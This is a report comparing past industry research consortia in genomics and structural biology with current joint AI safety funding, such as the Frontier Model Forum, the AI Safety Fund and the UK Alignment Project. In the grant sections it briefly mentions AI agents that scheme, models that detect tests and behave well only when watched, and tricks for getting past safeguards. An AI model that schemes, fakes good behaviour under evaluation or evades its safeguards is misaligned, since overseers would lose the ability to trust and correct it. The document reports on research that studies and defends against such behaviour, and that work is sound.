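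The Human Genome Project, by contrast, required its centres to publish sequences within 24 hours. Eisenberg pointed out that a private company could combine such data with its own to apply for a patent it could not otherwise have sought. The consortium avoided helping its rivals in this way because it held back SNPs until it had mapped them. The delay also left rivals unsure which SNPs were still worth patenting. However, scientists had to wait roughly three months for the data, and those who needed SNPs urgently could turn only to private collections in the meantime.

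The method also had a legal gap. Merges noted that other major patent systems counted a registration only from its publication, so the rival in the example above could still have applied in Europe in April. Designing the method was expensive as well, because lawyers from every company and the Wellcome Trust worked with outside counsel, and Morgan recalled that they took a long time to agree.

Nobody had early access, not even the members or the centres that found the SNPs. Morgan said one reason was that large companies sharing data only among themselves could have run into trouble with American antitrust law. Members also hoped regulators would more readily accept a diagnostic test if any scientist could check the markers behind it. They could still patent drugs they developed with the map, so they gave up very little that they planned to sell.

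The patents that members feared might not have been upheld anyway. The danger looked real when the consortium formed, because the Patent Office had granted Incyte a patent on gene tags in 1998. But the office adopted stricter guidelines in 2001, and after a court applied them in 2005, applicants had to know at least the biological function of a DNA sequence to patent it. Later, US Supreme Court decisions invalidated patents on naturally occurring DNA sequences and on links between genetic variants and health conditions, as ELSIhub's *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (2025) explains. The members could not have known this in 1999, and waiting for the courts would have left them exposed to such patents for years. By 2005, according to Sturdy, even the most confident commercial competitors had accepted that they might as well release their own SNPs.

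The later International HapMap Project, which many of the same members supported, used a licence instead. The project mapped groups of SNPs that people tend to inherit together. Users who wanted to see data on individuals had to promise not to prevent others from using the data, and to share it only with people who had made the same promise. The project removed this condition in 2004, when it opened all its data to the public (Sanger Institute, *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public*, 2004).

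### Does openness lead to more research?

The number of SNPs released does not show that free access helped anyone make discoveries. Celera, a company that raced the Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA, provides better evidence. It sold access to its data and restricted how people could use them. The restrictions on each gene lasted only until the public project sequenced that gene and let anyone use the data, which took two years at most.

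Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated how much Celera's restrictions mattered. One analysis compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced over the same period. The two groups looked similar beforehand, so a later difference was more likely to come from the restrictions. Another analysis followed individual genes over time to see whether research on them changed once the restrictions ended.

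Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development on its genes by about 20 to 30 percent, compared with similar genes that were freely available. In an earlier version of the study, Williams measured outcomes as of 2009, years after the restrictions had ended, so a short delay in access seems to have had a lasting effect.

The study compares Celera's genes with genes that were public from the start. It does not show that people would have been better off without Celera, because some of its genes might then have been sequenced later. And scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied others instead, in which case total research fell by less than 20 to 30 percent.

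By contrast, Sampat and Williams (2019) later found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on subsequent research or commercial investment. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to these outcomes. Patented genes had seemed more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would be misleading. Sampat and Williams dealt with this partly by using differences between patent examiners, as Ouellette (2015) explains in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. If some examiners approve more applications than others, chance partly decides which genes end up with a patent.

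The two results can both be right. A patent application describes the gene for anyone to read, and many scientists may carry on with their work whether or not the patent is granted. Celera's customers, however, had to pay or accept conditions before they could use the data. If this explanation is correct, the SNP Consortium did more good by making its data available to everyone than by preventing patents. Neither study looked at SNPs, though, and an average effect near zero could hide serious harm in a few cases where one owner blocked important work.

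### Why this project was easy to pool

The members could measure what they were paying for by counting the SNPs in the database, and the centres could check a sample for accuracy. This let the consortium write quarterly targets into contracts and compare three centres doing the same job. Interpretability researchers have no comparable unit of output. Counting features, for instance, would reward a team for finding many trivial ones.

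The scientists also knew how to make the map before the companies paid for it. The centres had tested their method in a pilot study and mainly needed to repeat it on a much larger scale. It was still uncertain whether SNPs would prove useful in medicine, and Human Genome News' *Major Drug Firms Create Public SNP Resource* (1999) gave this as a reason for companies to share the financial risk.

Because the project lasted two years and had a fixed fee, its members avoided several disputes that had troubled SEMATECH. They did not have to agree on a new research direction every few years, decide when to end the funding, or send away their best engineers. The finished map remained useful without a large permanent staff.

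The members also faced a common threat from firms such as Genset, which wanted to sell them access to SNPs. Every drug company stood to pay more if those firms succeeded, so each had a reason to want the map made public even if its direct competitors used it too. Sturdy argues that the companies acted to protect their dominant position in the drug industry rather than out of public spirit. That seems right, and it helps explain why they accepted free-riding. Competitors who used the map without paying did not make it less useful to the members, whereas a company that owned the markers could have charged them all.

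## The Structural Genomics Consortium and its confidential target lists

Every member of the SNP Consortium wanted the same finished map, so none had to say which part mattered most to it. Some of the same companies later wanted to know the shapes of particular proteins. Because the human body has more than 20,000 proteins, a company that asked for a particular one would give its rivals a clue about which drugs it was working on. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), a charity jointly funded by drug companies, governments and foundations, lets its members nominate proteins in confidence and then publishes the results for everyone.

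### Why structures and probes help every company

Most medicines work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists* gives the example of aspirin, which blocks a protein involved in swelling and pain. A drug has to fit its protein like a key in a lock, so chemists can design one faster if they know the protein's three-dimensional structure, meaning the positions of its atoms. The SGC estimates that a structure can speed up the discovery of a medicine by 18 months or more.

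A company that has a protein's structure still has to find a molecule that binds to the protein, improve it, check that it is safe and test it in patients. It can patent the resulting drug. A rival with the same structure would have to do all the same work itself, so companies can share structures and still compete on drugs.

The SGC also makes chemical probes. A probe is a small molecule that binds strongly to one protein inside living cells and has little effect on others. Researchers use it to block the protein and see whether this affects a disease. A probe is usually not a drug, because it does not have to be safe for patients or stay in the body long enough to treat them. *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets*, a set of SGC slides from 2010, gives the public partnership the job of making probes and using them to explore what proteins do. Companies then search for their own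 compounds and pay for safety studies and clinical trials.

One probe can be useful in many fields. The SGC released a probe called UNC0638 in June 2010, before publishing a paper on it. The slides list outside groups using it to study leukaemia, dormant HIV infection and cocaine addiction.

The slides also show how much companies can waste when they keep early results private. More than 60 organisations had patented early work on drugs against aurora kinases, a group of proteins involved in cell division. Fifteen compounds had reached clinical trials, and the SGC estimated total spending at over £200 million. But no trial results were public, so each company risked repeating another's failure.

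### Founders, fees and control

Rob Cooke of Glaxo Wellcome, inspired by the SNP Consortium, suggested the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) to other drug companies in 1999, according to the SGC's *How did the SGC get formed?* The Wellcome Trust joined the discussions in 2000, and Alan Williamson, who had designed the Merck Gene Index, helped with the business plan. The SGC began in 2003 with $95 million from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the Wellcome Trust and Canadian public funders. It opened laboratories in Oxford and Toronto and promised the structures of 350 human proteins by July 2007.

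GSK was the only company in the SGC at first. *Institutional and Organizational Factors for Enabling Data Access, Exchange and Use* (Welch, Louafi and colleagues, 2016), a study based partly on interviews with SGC managers, scientists and members, argues that this made the rules easier to set. The SGC negotiated open publication with one company, and companies that joined later had much less power to change the terms.

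All members pay the same fee. Welch and colleagues put it at $7 million to $8 million for four to five years, while the SGC's FAQ lists €5 million. Some small companies asked to join without paying the fee, but the SGC refused because it believed equal payments kept members equal. SEMATECH's minimum dues had also kept small chipmakers out.

Each member appoints one director to the board, which sets goals for about five years and reviews them annually. Members also appoint scientists to committees that check the quality of the research. But the SGC's managers choose the individual projects and don't need every member to agree. Aled Edwards, the SGC's chief executive, said this freed the consortium to work on less fashionable proteins (*A conversation with Aled Edwards*, Donner, 2014). The SGC hires its own scientists instead of coordinating professors who have separate research plans. Edwards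 said people lost their jobs if the SGC missed its targets.

Henderson (2015), in *Structural Genomics Consortium expands as open source approach gains new adherents*, put the budget at about $160 million for the phase then ending and $150 million for the next. One company's fee would be about 5 to 7 percent of the $150 million, depending on whether Henderson meant American or Canadian dollars. Edwards claimed that a company got at least $10 of research for each dollar it gave the SGC, compared with $1 for each dollar it spent internally. That ratio overstates the company's return, because it values research that other members requested at its full cost.

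Edwards said that governments asked why their money was needed if industry valued the work, while companies asked why they should pay for basic science. He thought both were necessary because many academics would refuse to collaborate with a body that only drug companies funded, and without the companies the SGC's scientists would be tempted to slow down and pursue whatever they found most interesting.

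### How confidential nomination works

A member has to tell someone which proteins it wants, but it doesn't have to tell its competitors. The SGC's managers act as intermediaries.

1. Each member privately nominates proteins. The managers do not show its choices to the other companies.
2. The managers draw on the combined nominations to choose targets, and try to satisfy as many requests as they can.
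3. The SGC's scientists try to work out the structures. Some proteins are very difficult to study, so a nomination does not guarantee a result.
4. The SGC puts each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a free public database, without saying who nominated the protein.

Suppose nine companies each nominate 20 different proteins, and the SGC solves 90 of the 180. Each company would recognise its own proteins among the 90 and know that other members had nominated the rest, but not which member had nominated which protein. If two companies nominated the same protein, the SGC would solve it once, and neither would learn of the other's interest.

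This protection depends on having enough members. If the only members were two companies, each could work out the other's nominations by removing its own from the list. Charities and governments can also nominate proteins, which helps hide the companies' choices. This mattered most in the early years, when GSK was the only company and anyone might have guessed that it had requested a protein with obvious commercial value.

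Chemical probes are harder to keep confidential because company chemists help make them. According to Welch and colleagues, the SGC allowed no more than two companies to work on the same probe. All the companies knew which projects were under way, but only the SGC's managers knew which company was working on each. A project manager met each company privately every six to eight weeks, and reports to the board combined the results or left out names.

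The SGC also searched companies' private collections of compounds, showing academic scientists only the few compounds relevant to the project. But secrecy may not last after publication, because the SGC publishes about a quarter of its papers with industry, and a joint paper normally names its authors' employers.

Members have to trust the managers, who know more about each company's interests than any competitor does. Markus Perkmann and Henri Schildt studied the SGC as a "boundary organization", an intermediary between companies and universities, in a 2015 article that the SGC announced in *Lessons on managing open collaborations between industry and academia*. Welch and colleagues similarly call the SGC a trusted broker, and they found that clear rules helped to build this trust. But the SGC had survived for more than a decade when they studied it, and a new consortium would have to earn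 trust before it had a record.

Confidential lists also make outside evaluation harder. *Structural genomics and the organisation of open science* (Sá and Tamtik, 2011) explains that research centres that determine protein structures on a large scale agreed in 2001 to share their target lists. Public lists help other groups avoid duplicate work and let anyone check a centre's progress. When nominations are secret, outsiders cannot tell what share of requests the SGC has met, though each member can check what happened to its own. A goal based on the number of structures could tempt managers to choose the easiest proteins.

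### What members receive that free-riders do not

Anyone can download the SGC's structures without paying, and Edwards admitted that there was "some truth" in the complaint that companies were supporting their competitors. But members can nominate the proteins they need, which gives them a good chance of getting results that fit their own research, while free-riders have to wait and see which proteins the SGC studies.

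Members can also join probe projects and send scientists to work in the SGC's laboratories. They learn which methods failed, meet academic specialists and see how the experiments work in practice. The academics benefit from industry's experience too, and Edwards described access to companies' medicinal chemists as "priceless".

Sources disagree about whether members also see results first. The SGC promises in its FAQ to publish immediately, and Sá and Tamtik wrote that it released structures as soon as it discovered them. They concluded that companies paid to influence the research agenda and did not receive privileged access to discoveries. Five years later, Welch and colleagues reported that the board had extended the time members had to use results before publication from 12 months to 24.

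Both accounts could be partly right if the delay applied mainly to probes, which had become a larger part of the SGC's work by 2016. But Welch and colleagues said it applied to research outcomes in general. A two-year delay would make the results a temporary club good and give the companies a much longer head start than SRC's members get. It would also make the SGC weaker evidence that companies will pay for research without early access.

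The SGC does not let any member, public or private, patent the structures, probes or antibodies it produces, and it does not negotiate exceptions. Unlike the SNP Consortium, which filed patent applications to block rival patents, the SGC relies on publishing its results. Members can still patent drugs they develop later.

The ban also saves time, because the SGC can work with several companies on the same project without first negotiating who will own the result. The *SGC Open Science Trust Agreement* requires scientists who want the SGC's research materials to agree to act as trustees of them. The SGC aims to keep both the materials and the resulting research free of patent restrictions.

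### Output and evaluations

The SGC exceeded its first two targets. It solved 465 human protein structures by 2007 against a goal of 350, and another 692 by 2011 against a goal of 650. The initial $95 million comes to about $204,000 for each of the first 465, including the cost of setting up laboratories. In 2010 the SGC put its cost at about $150,000 per structure, including equipment. According to its FAQ, a new structure can cost as much as $1 million, but Sá and Tamtik give about $100,000 as a possible cost for large-scale centres. The SGC's structures therefore cost much less than the most expensive individual projects, but not clearly less than those of similar programmes.

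Sá and Tamtik counted 843 SGC structures in the Protein Data Bank in 2010, which placed it sixth among structural genomics centres. Japan's RIKEN institute came first with 2,675. These totals are a poor measure of relative value, because the SGC concentrated on human proteins with medical uses while other centres worked on a wider range. Harding, a scientist at the SGC in Toronto, reported in 2023 that it had contributed 15 percent of all human protein structures solved by then.

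Probes are much more expensive. Edwards said in 2014 that each cost over $2 million to make, so a company's fee to the SGC would cover only three or four. In 2013 the SGC gave away more than 1,500 samples. University of Toronto Magazine reports that earlier, the SGC, a Boston scientist and advisers from GSK made a compound that killed cancer cells, which the SGC then offered to anyone "with no strings attached".

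The SGC commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, and Canada's Institute on Governance to assess its work. RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* used several methods, including interviews with people involved. Investors regarded the SGC's research as reliable and easy to reproduce, and many saw it as a way to reduce the risk of entering new areas of science. A clear majority of interviewees welcomed open access. The evaluators concluded that the SGC was a viable model with efficiency advantages over existing public and commercial research.

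Interviews are good evidence of why members keep paying, but weaker evidence that the research would not have happened otherwise, especially when many of the interviewees had invested in the organisation or worked with it. Edwards himself thought a dozen top scientists would also have published good papers with the SGC's money. He said the real benefit came from giving away tools and studying proteins that others neglected.

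It is also hard to tell how far the structures led to new medicines. Edwards told Henderson that the SGC's work had generated dozens of clinical trials, but a trial may fail, and a company might have run it without the SGC's work. *The SGC beyond structural genomics* (2017), a paper about the SGC's plans, conceded that the promise of using structures to find drug-like molecules more efficiently "remains largely unfulfilled". The SGC had shown that it could meet a target for the number of structures it produced, but drug discovery also depended on many other steps.

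### Changing members and new projects

The SGC has kept going even though several companies have left, including GSK, which first proposed it.

| Date | Company members |
|---|---|
| First years | GSK |
| 2010 | GSK, Merck, Novartis |
| 2016 | AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Janssen, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Takeda |
| 2020–2025 | AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Genentech, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Merck & Co, Pfizer, Takeda |

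The table leaves out Eli Lilly. The company joined along with Pfizer in 2011, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery*, but was no longer listed as a funder in 2015. Fixed funding periods probably make such departures easier to manage, because a company can finish one period and not join the next. The research also changed as members joined and left. GSK proposed the move into probes, and that work attracted most of the later companies.

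Public funding was less dependable. A Swedish laboratory closed because it lost government support, although Sweden's Karolinska Institute later rejoined. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research withdrew as a member after about ten years. Genome Canada had given $41.1 million since 2003, but in 2015 it told Henderson that it could not promise money beyond 2017 until the federal government renewed Genome Canada's own funding.

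The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) reports more than 4,000 published structures and over 200 probes, plus more than 140 probes donated by companies and universities. It leads Target 2035, an international project to develop by 2035 probes or other compounds that alter the activity of most human proteins. Even if each of these roughly 340 probes acted on a different protein, they would cover less than 2 percent of human proteins. Existing drugs and other groups' probes cover some more, but the goal is still very distant.

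The SGC hopes that AI will make probes cheaper by predicting which molecules bind to a protein. Training such systems requires large sets of reliable measurements, so the SGC is testing proteins against many molecules and publishing the data. Scientists who send in a purified protein and let the SGC publish the measurements get free testing and a list of molecules that bind to it. Researchers who want to build prediction models can join a separate network for free. Companies that join the SGC itself still get a say in its overall direction and can work with its scientists on their own priorities.

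### Contributions in kind and the Innovative Medicines Initiative

Consortium members can also contribute staff time, materials, data or equipment instead of cash. The SGC has used such in-kind contributions alongside its fees. For its first large probe programme, GSK, Pfizer and Novartis each provided the equivalent of eight full-time employees. The Wellcome Trust gave £4.1 million, Ontario $5 million and Sweden $3 million. The SGC valued the total at more than $50 million, but its slides do not show how it priced the companies' share.

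The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) applied this approach on a much larger scale. The European Union and the European drug industry's trade association launched it in 2008 with a budget of €2 billion. The EU provided half in cash, which went mainly to universities, small companies and other public-interest partners. Large drug companies provided the other half, mostly in kind, and received none of the EU's money. A second programme began in 2014 with a budget of up to €3.3 billion.

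IMI was also more flexible than the SGC about ownership. Participants kept their background rights, generally owned the results they produced, and could patent them. They gave one another the access needed to carry out the project. This let companies contribute valuable compounds and data without giving them up, but each project needed its own agreement about access and use. The SGC avoids most of that negotiation by refusing patents altogether.

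In 2015 IMI announced a project, led by the SGC, to find and test new drug targets. Henderson valued the project at £42 million. Welch and colleagues reported that the SGC had set its membership fee to match a grant from IMI. The companies' payments therefore helped bring in public money for research that everyone could use.

In-kind contributions can be worth more to a project than cash, because a university cannot easily hire a team of experienced drug chemists or buy a company's private collection of compounds. But they are hard to value. If a government matches contributions one for one and a company values €8 million of staff time at €10 million, the government pays €2 million too much. To catch the error, it would need to check salaries, hours and the value of materials that nobody sells, whereas it can verify a cash fee from a bank statement.

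## What AI developers already fund together

Since 2023, several competing AI developers have funded a joint industry body, and some have paid into research funds alongside governments and charities. The amounts are far smaller than those chipmakers and drug companies pooled, and little of the money is known to have gone to interpretability.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to identify good safety practices for the most capable AI models, support research and help companies share information. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum has the tax status of an American trade association, although it does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees and supply its board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole.

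To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models on a large scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company somewhat behind the leaders can qualify.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one board member from each of the six companies. Four of these board members have "policy" or "global affairs" in their job titles. SEMATECH's member companies, by contrast, had senior executives follow individual research projects through a technical advisory board. The Forum's board seems better suited to agreeing on common practices than to directing research.

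The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal fees and the Forum had no other income, each paid $500,000 in 2025, half the minimum SEMATECH charged small chipmakers in the 1980s. Programmes made up 61 percent of spending in 2025, up from 55 percent, and administration made up 35 percent, down from 42 percent.

Much of the Forum's programme work consists of expert meetings and published guidance. The work covers biological risks, cyberattacks, model security and companies' written frameworks for managing severe risks. Interpretability is not one of the Forum's workstreams.

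### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. The donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at just over $10 million, while the annual report calls it a $12 million initiative. Neither source breaks the total down by donor, so the companies' share is unclear. Amazon and Meta are not among the listed supporters.

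The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. They worked on tests of biological risk, ways to deal with dangerous capabilities and methods of identifying deceptive AI behaviour. The fund supported a project by the nonprofit SecureBio that produced 322 questions to test whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Another project, by Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts about the misuse of bacteria and will release them only after a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

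Tests like these are easy for rivals to fund together because every developer needs to check its models for the same dangers, and none expects to win customers by having better test questions about viruses. But the tests measure what users can learn from a model and don't show how the model arrives at its answers.

The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum's board consists of employees of companies whose models the grantees may test, so the change removed a layer of separation between the companies and the researchers. The Forum chose the next recipients through what it calls "a rigorous review process", but did not name the reviewers in its announcement.

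The second round was also slow. The fund requested proposals in late 2024 and awarded grants in November 2025. More than 100 applicants competed for 11 grants, which totaled just over $5.2 million and averaged about $475,000.

The two rounds come to about $9.2 million. Even if the fund started with $12 million, at most $2.8 million is left, before subtracting running costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security. It has not mentioned further contributions from the companies.

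### Eleven grants, none on model internals

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists each grant's recipient and title. The table sorts the grants by subject.

| Subject | Grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 4 | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois |
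| Monitoring and governing AI agents | 3 | Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
| Resistance to attacks on safeguards | 1 | FAR.AI |
| Model internals | 0 | None |

Some of these placements are uncertain because the titles give limited detail. SecureBio's grant, for example, is for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on work that could enable large-scale harm, so it could also belong in the third row. But no title mentions interpretability or model internals.

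Apollo Research's project is the closest in purpose to interpretability. It aims to catch agents that scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers do not want. However, the project's title describes its monitors as "black box", so they judge an agent by its visible behaviour without examining its internal computations. Other grantees could still use interpretability tools for part of their work.

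The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as AI-generated images. That left interpretability teams little to apply for, so the absence of interpretability grants reflects what the fund requested and is not evidence that reviewers thought such proposals were weak. Outside researchers' lack of access to the internals of private models may also have contributed.

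### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them.

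The fund began with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its public backers include two British research funders, UKRI and ARIA, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia. Four companies contribute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business). Google is not listed as a backer. The other backers are mostly charities and investment funds, including Schmidt Sciences.

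OpenAI paid £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million added in February. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR put in $1 million (presumably Canadian dollars) for four projects in Canada, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

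Researchers can also receive computing time. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the fund started with £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Like the drug companies' contributions in kind, the credits are hard to value, because £5 million at list price may cost Amazon much less to provide. Researchers could use the credits for interpretability experiments on open-weights models.

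AISI runs the selection. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. It then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding, about one in thirteen applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The number of applications suggests that researchers could use more money, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected projects were worth funding.

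A separate group of advisers guides the fund's direction. Most of the advisers the UK AISI lists are university professors, including Yoshua Bengio. The list also includes the head of Redwood Research and a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the UK AISI chose, according to Business Today. The timing supports this, because AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, announced its grant nine days before OpenAI announced its contribution. OpenAI may have made it possible to fund more projects, but the process was already well advanced when it joined. AISI also keeps control after the award, because it normally pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones.

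Interpretability was within the fund's scope, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. Suggested topics included detecting when a model is lying and finding cheaper ways to train sparse autoencoders. But the three projects that AISI chose to illustrate the range of its grants do not clearly fit the definition of interpretability:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning.
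- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory could affect its behaviour.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

Two of the Canadian grants also concern other subjects. According to Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, one is for research on correcting unwanted behaviour through further training, and the other is for research on estimating how often rare failures occur. Each grant provides $165,000 for one year, with the option of a second year.

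The ELLIS Institute's project is more likely to involve interpretability. It will study whether models can tell that they are being tested, which matters because a model might behave well only during tests. Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the project's leaders, has already altered a model's internal representation of being tested, so the new work may use similar methods. Other grants among the 60 may also involve interpretability, but AISI's announcement gives no total for the subject.

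In February, UK AISI and the government both promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme that year unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had prepared for the summer round had to look elsewhere, and a team cannot easily hire people for several years if it relies on a fund that may not reopen.

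### A fund led by one developer

In June 2026, Google DeepMind led another fund, of up to $10 million, for research on the risks that arise when AI agents from different organisations interact (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Agents that trade with one another, for example, might cause sudden economic disruption that tests of each agent alone would miss. No rival developer joined the fund. Google DeepMind's partners were Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org.

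The money is for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, safer systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control agents after release. Researchers might use interpretability for some of this work, but the call focuses on interactions between agents.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the terms, and one criterion is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. That criterion is close to the economic case for joint funding, and general interpretability methods could also meet it.

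The partners run a joint application process, but each project may be funded by only one or some of them, and those funders can add their own conditions. A partner can therefore fund only the work it likes best. Schmidt Sciences manages the process and does not normally seek ownership of inventions. Companies may take part in projects but cannot lead them. Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to announce awards in the autumn.

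If the larger estimate for the AI Safety Fund is correct, the three funds total about $58 million, using the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's payment. That is about $19 million a year over the three years since October 2023, or roughly a tenth of SEMATECH's annual budget before adjusting for inflation. Governments and charities provided part of the $58 million, and most of the work was on subjects other than interpretability. It is encouraging that the developers were willing to pay into these funds, but contributions this small are weak evidence that they would pay the much larger dues of a research consortium.

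### Warnings that developers share

In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share three kinds of information about frontier AI. The annual report describes them as follows:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as a way to get past its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including details of who is attacking and how.
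- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

Sending a warning takes little effort or money and can help a competitor, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. The sender also benefits if the warning prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry. Members can therefore share warnings without agreeing on who should pay for what, although competition law still limits what rivals may tell one another.

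The agreement might cover some interpretability findings that developers would not want to publish. For example, if Anthropic found a feature like Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal feature in a newer model, the finding could count as a vulnerability. But the three categories cover dangers, so they don't oblige members to share the methods or tools that revealed a flaw.

The Forum has also proposed three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests. Companies would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. Developers could sort interpretability findings the same way instead of choosing between full publication and secrecy.

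The Forum's mandate includes helping governments and civil society share information, but the 2025 agreement is between its member companies. The annual report does not state how many warnings they have exchanged or whether any company changed a model as a result, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved.

### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

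Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the new body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. As of early December, there was no sign of a launch.

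The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. None of the reported plans includes paying for research. Hassabis wanted "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, for skilled staff and the computing power needed for large-scale tests. The authority could still increase demand for interpretability by requiring developers to examine a model's internals before release, which would give them a stronger reason to share the cost of better tools. Nothing in the reports suggests that the companies have agreed to such a requirement.

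The comparison with FINRA has limits. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A developer that disliked the standards could refuse to join an authority without government backing. It is also unclear how the authority would punish a member that broke the standards.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the real dispute was over "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Large companies might choose tests that only they can afford, or approve the methods they already use. This danger is real even though Cohere competes with these companies and has an interest in avoiding expensive rules. Bill Gates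 also said that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

Hassabis argues that industry has to pay most of the body's costs if it is to attract first-rate staff and obtain enough computing power. The companies can also point out that they sought federal oversight before deciding to go ahead alone. These are good reasons for developers to provide the money, but they do not justify letting developers write the rules. The two roles can be separated, as they were in the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helped fund while a government institute chose the grants.

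The same concern applies less to a joint research fund, because publishing a new interpretability method does not oblige anyone to use it. Members could still steer money away from questions that might embarrass them, such as whether a safeguard they advertise works. They could do this without rejecting any proposals, by leaving those questions out of the call for applications.

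## Interpretability tools released by single AI developers

Joint funds have paid for little interpretability research, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each built interpretability tools at their own expense and released them publicly, much as Merck did with its gene index. The released tools run on open-weights models, and the companies keep the versions for their strongest models private.

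### Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope

In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, the second generation of Google's fairly small open-weights language models. A language model processes text in stages called layers, and each autoencoder translates the model's internal state at one point in that process into features. The overview *Gemma Scope* reports more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. They cover every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the model with 27 billion.

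To train the autoencoders, Google DeepMind ran Gemma 2 on a large amount of text and saved its internal states, which filled about 22 petabytes (22 million gigabytes). Few university groups could have afforded the project, which used more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a larger set of tools for all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools contain over 1 trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest of these models, and the project stored about 110 petabytes of data. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing it for a month would cost $2.2 million, though Google owns its data centres and probably paid less.

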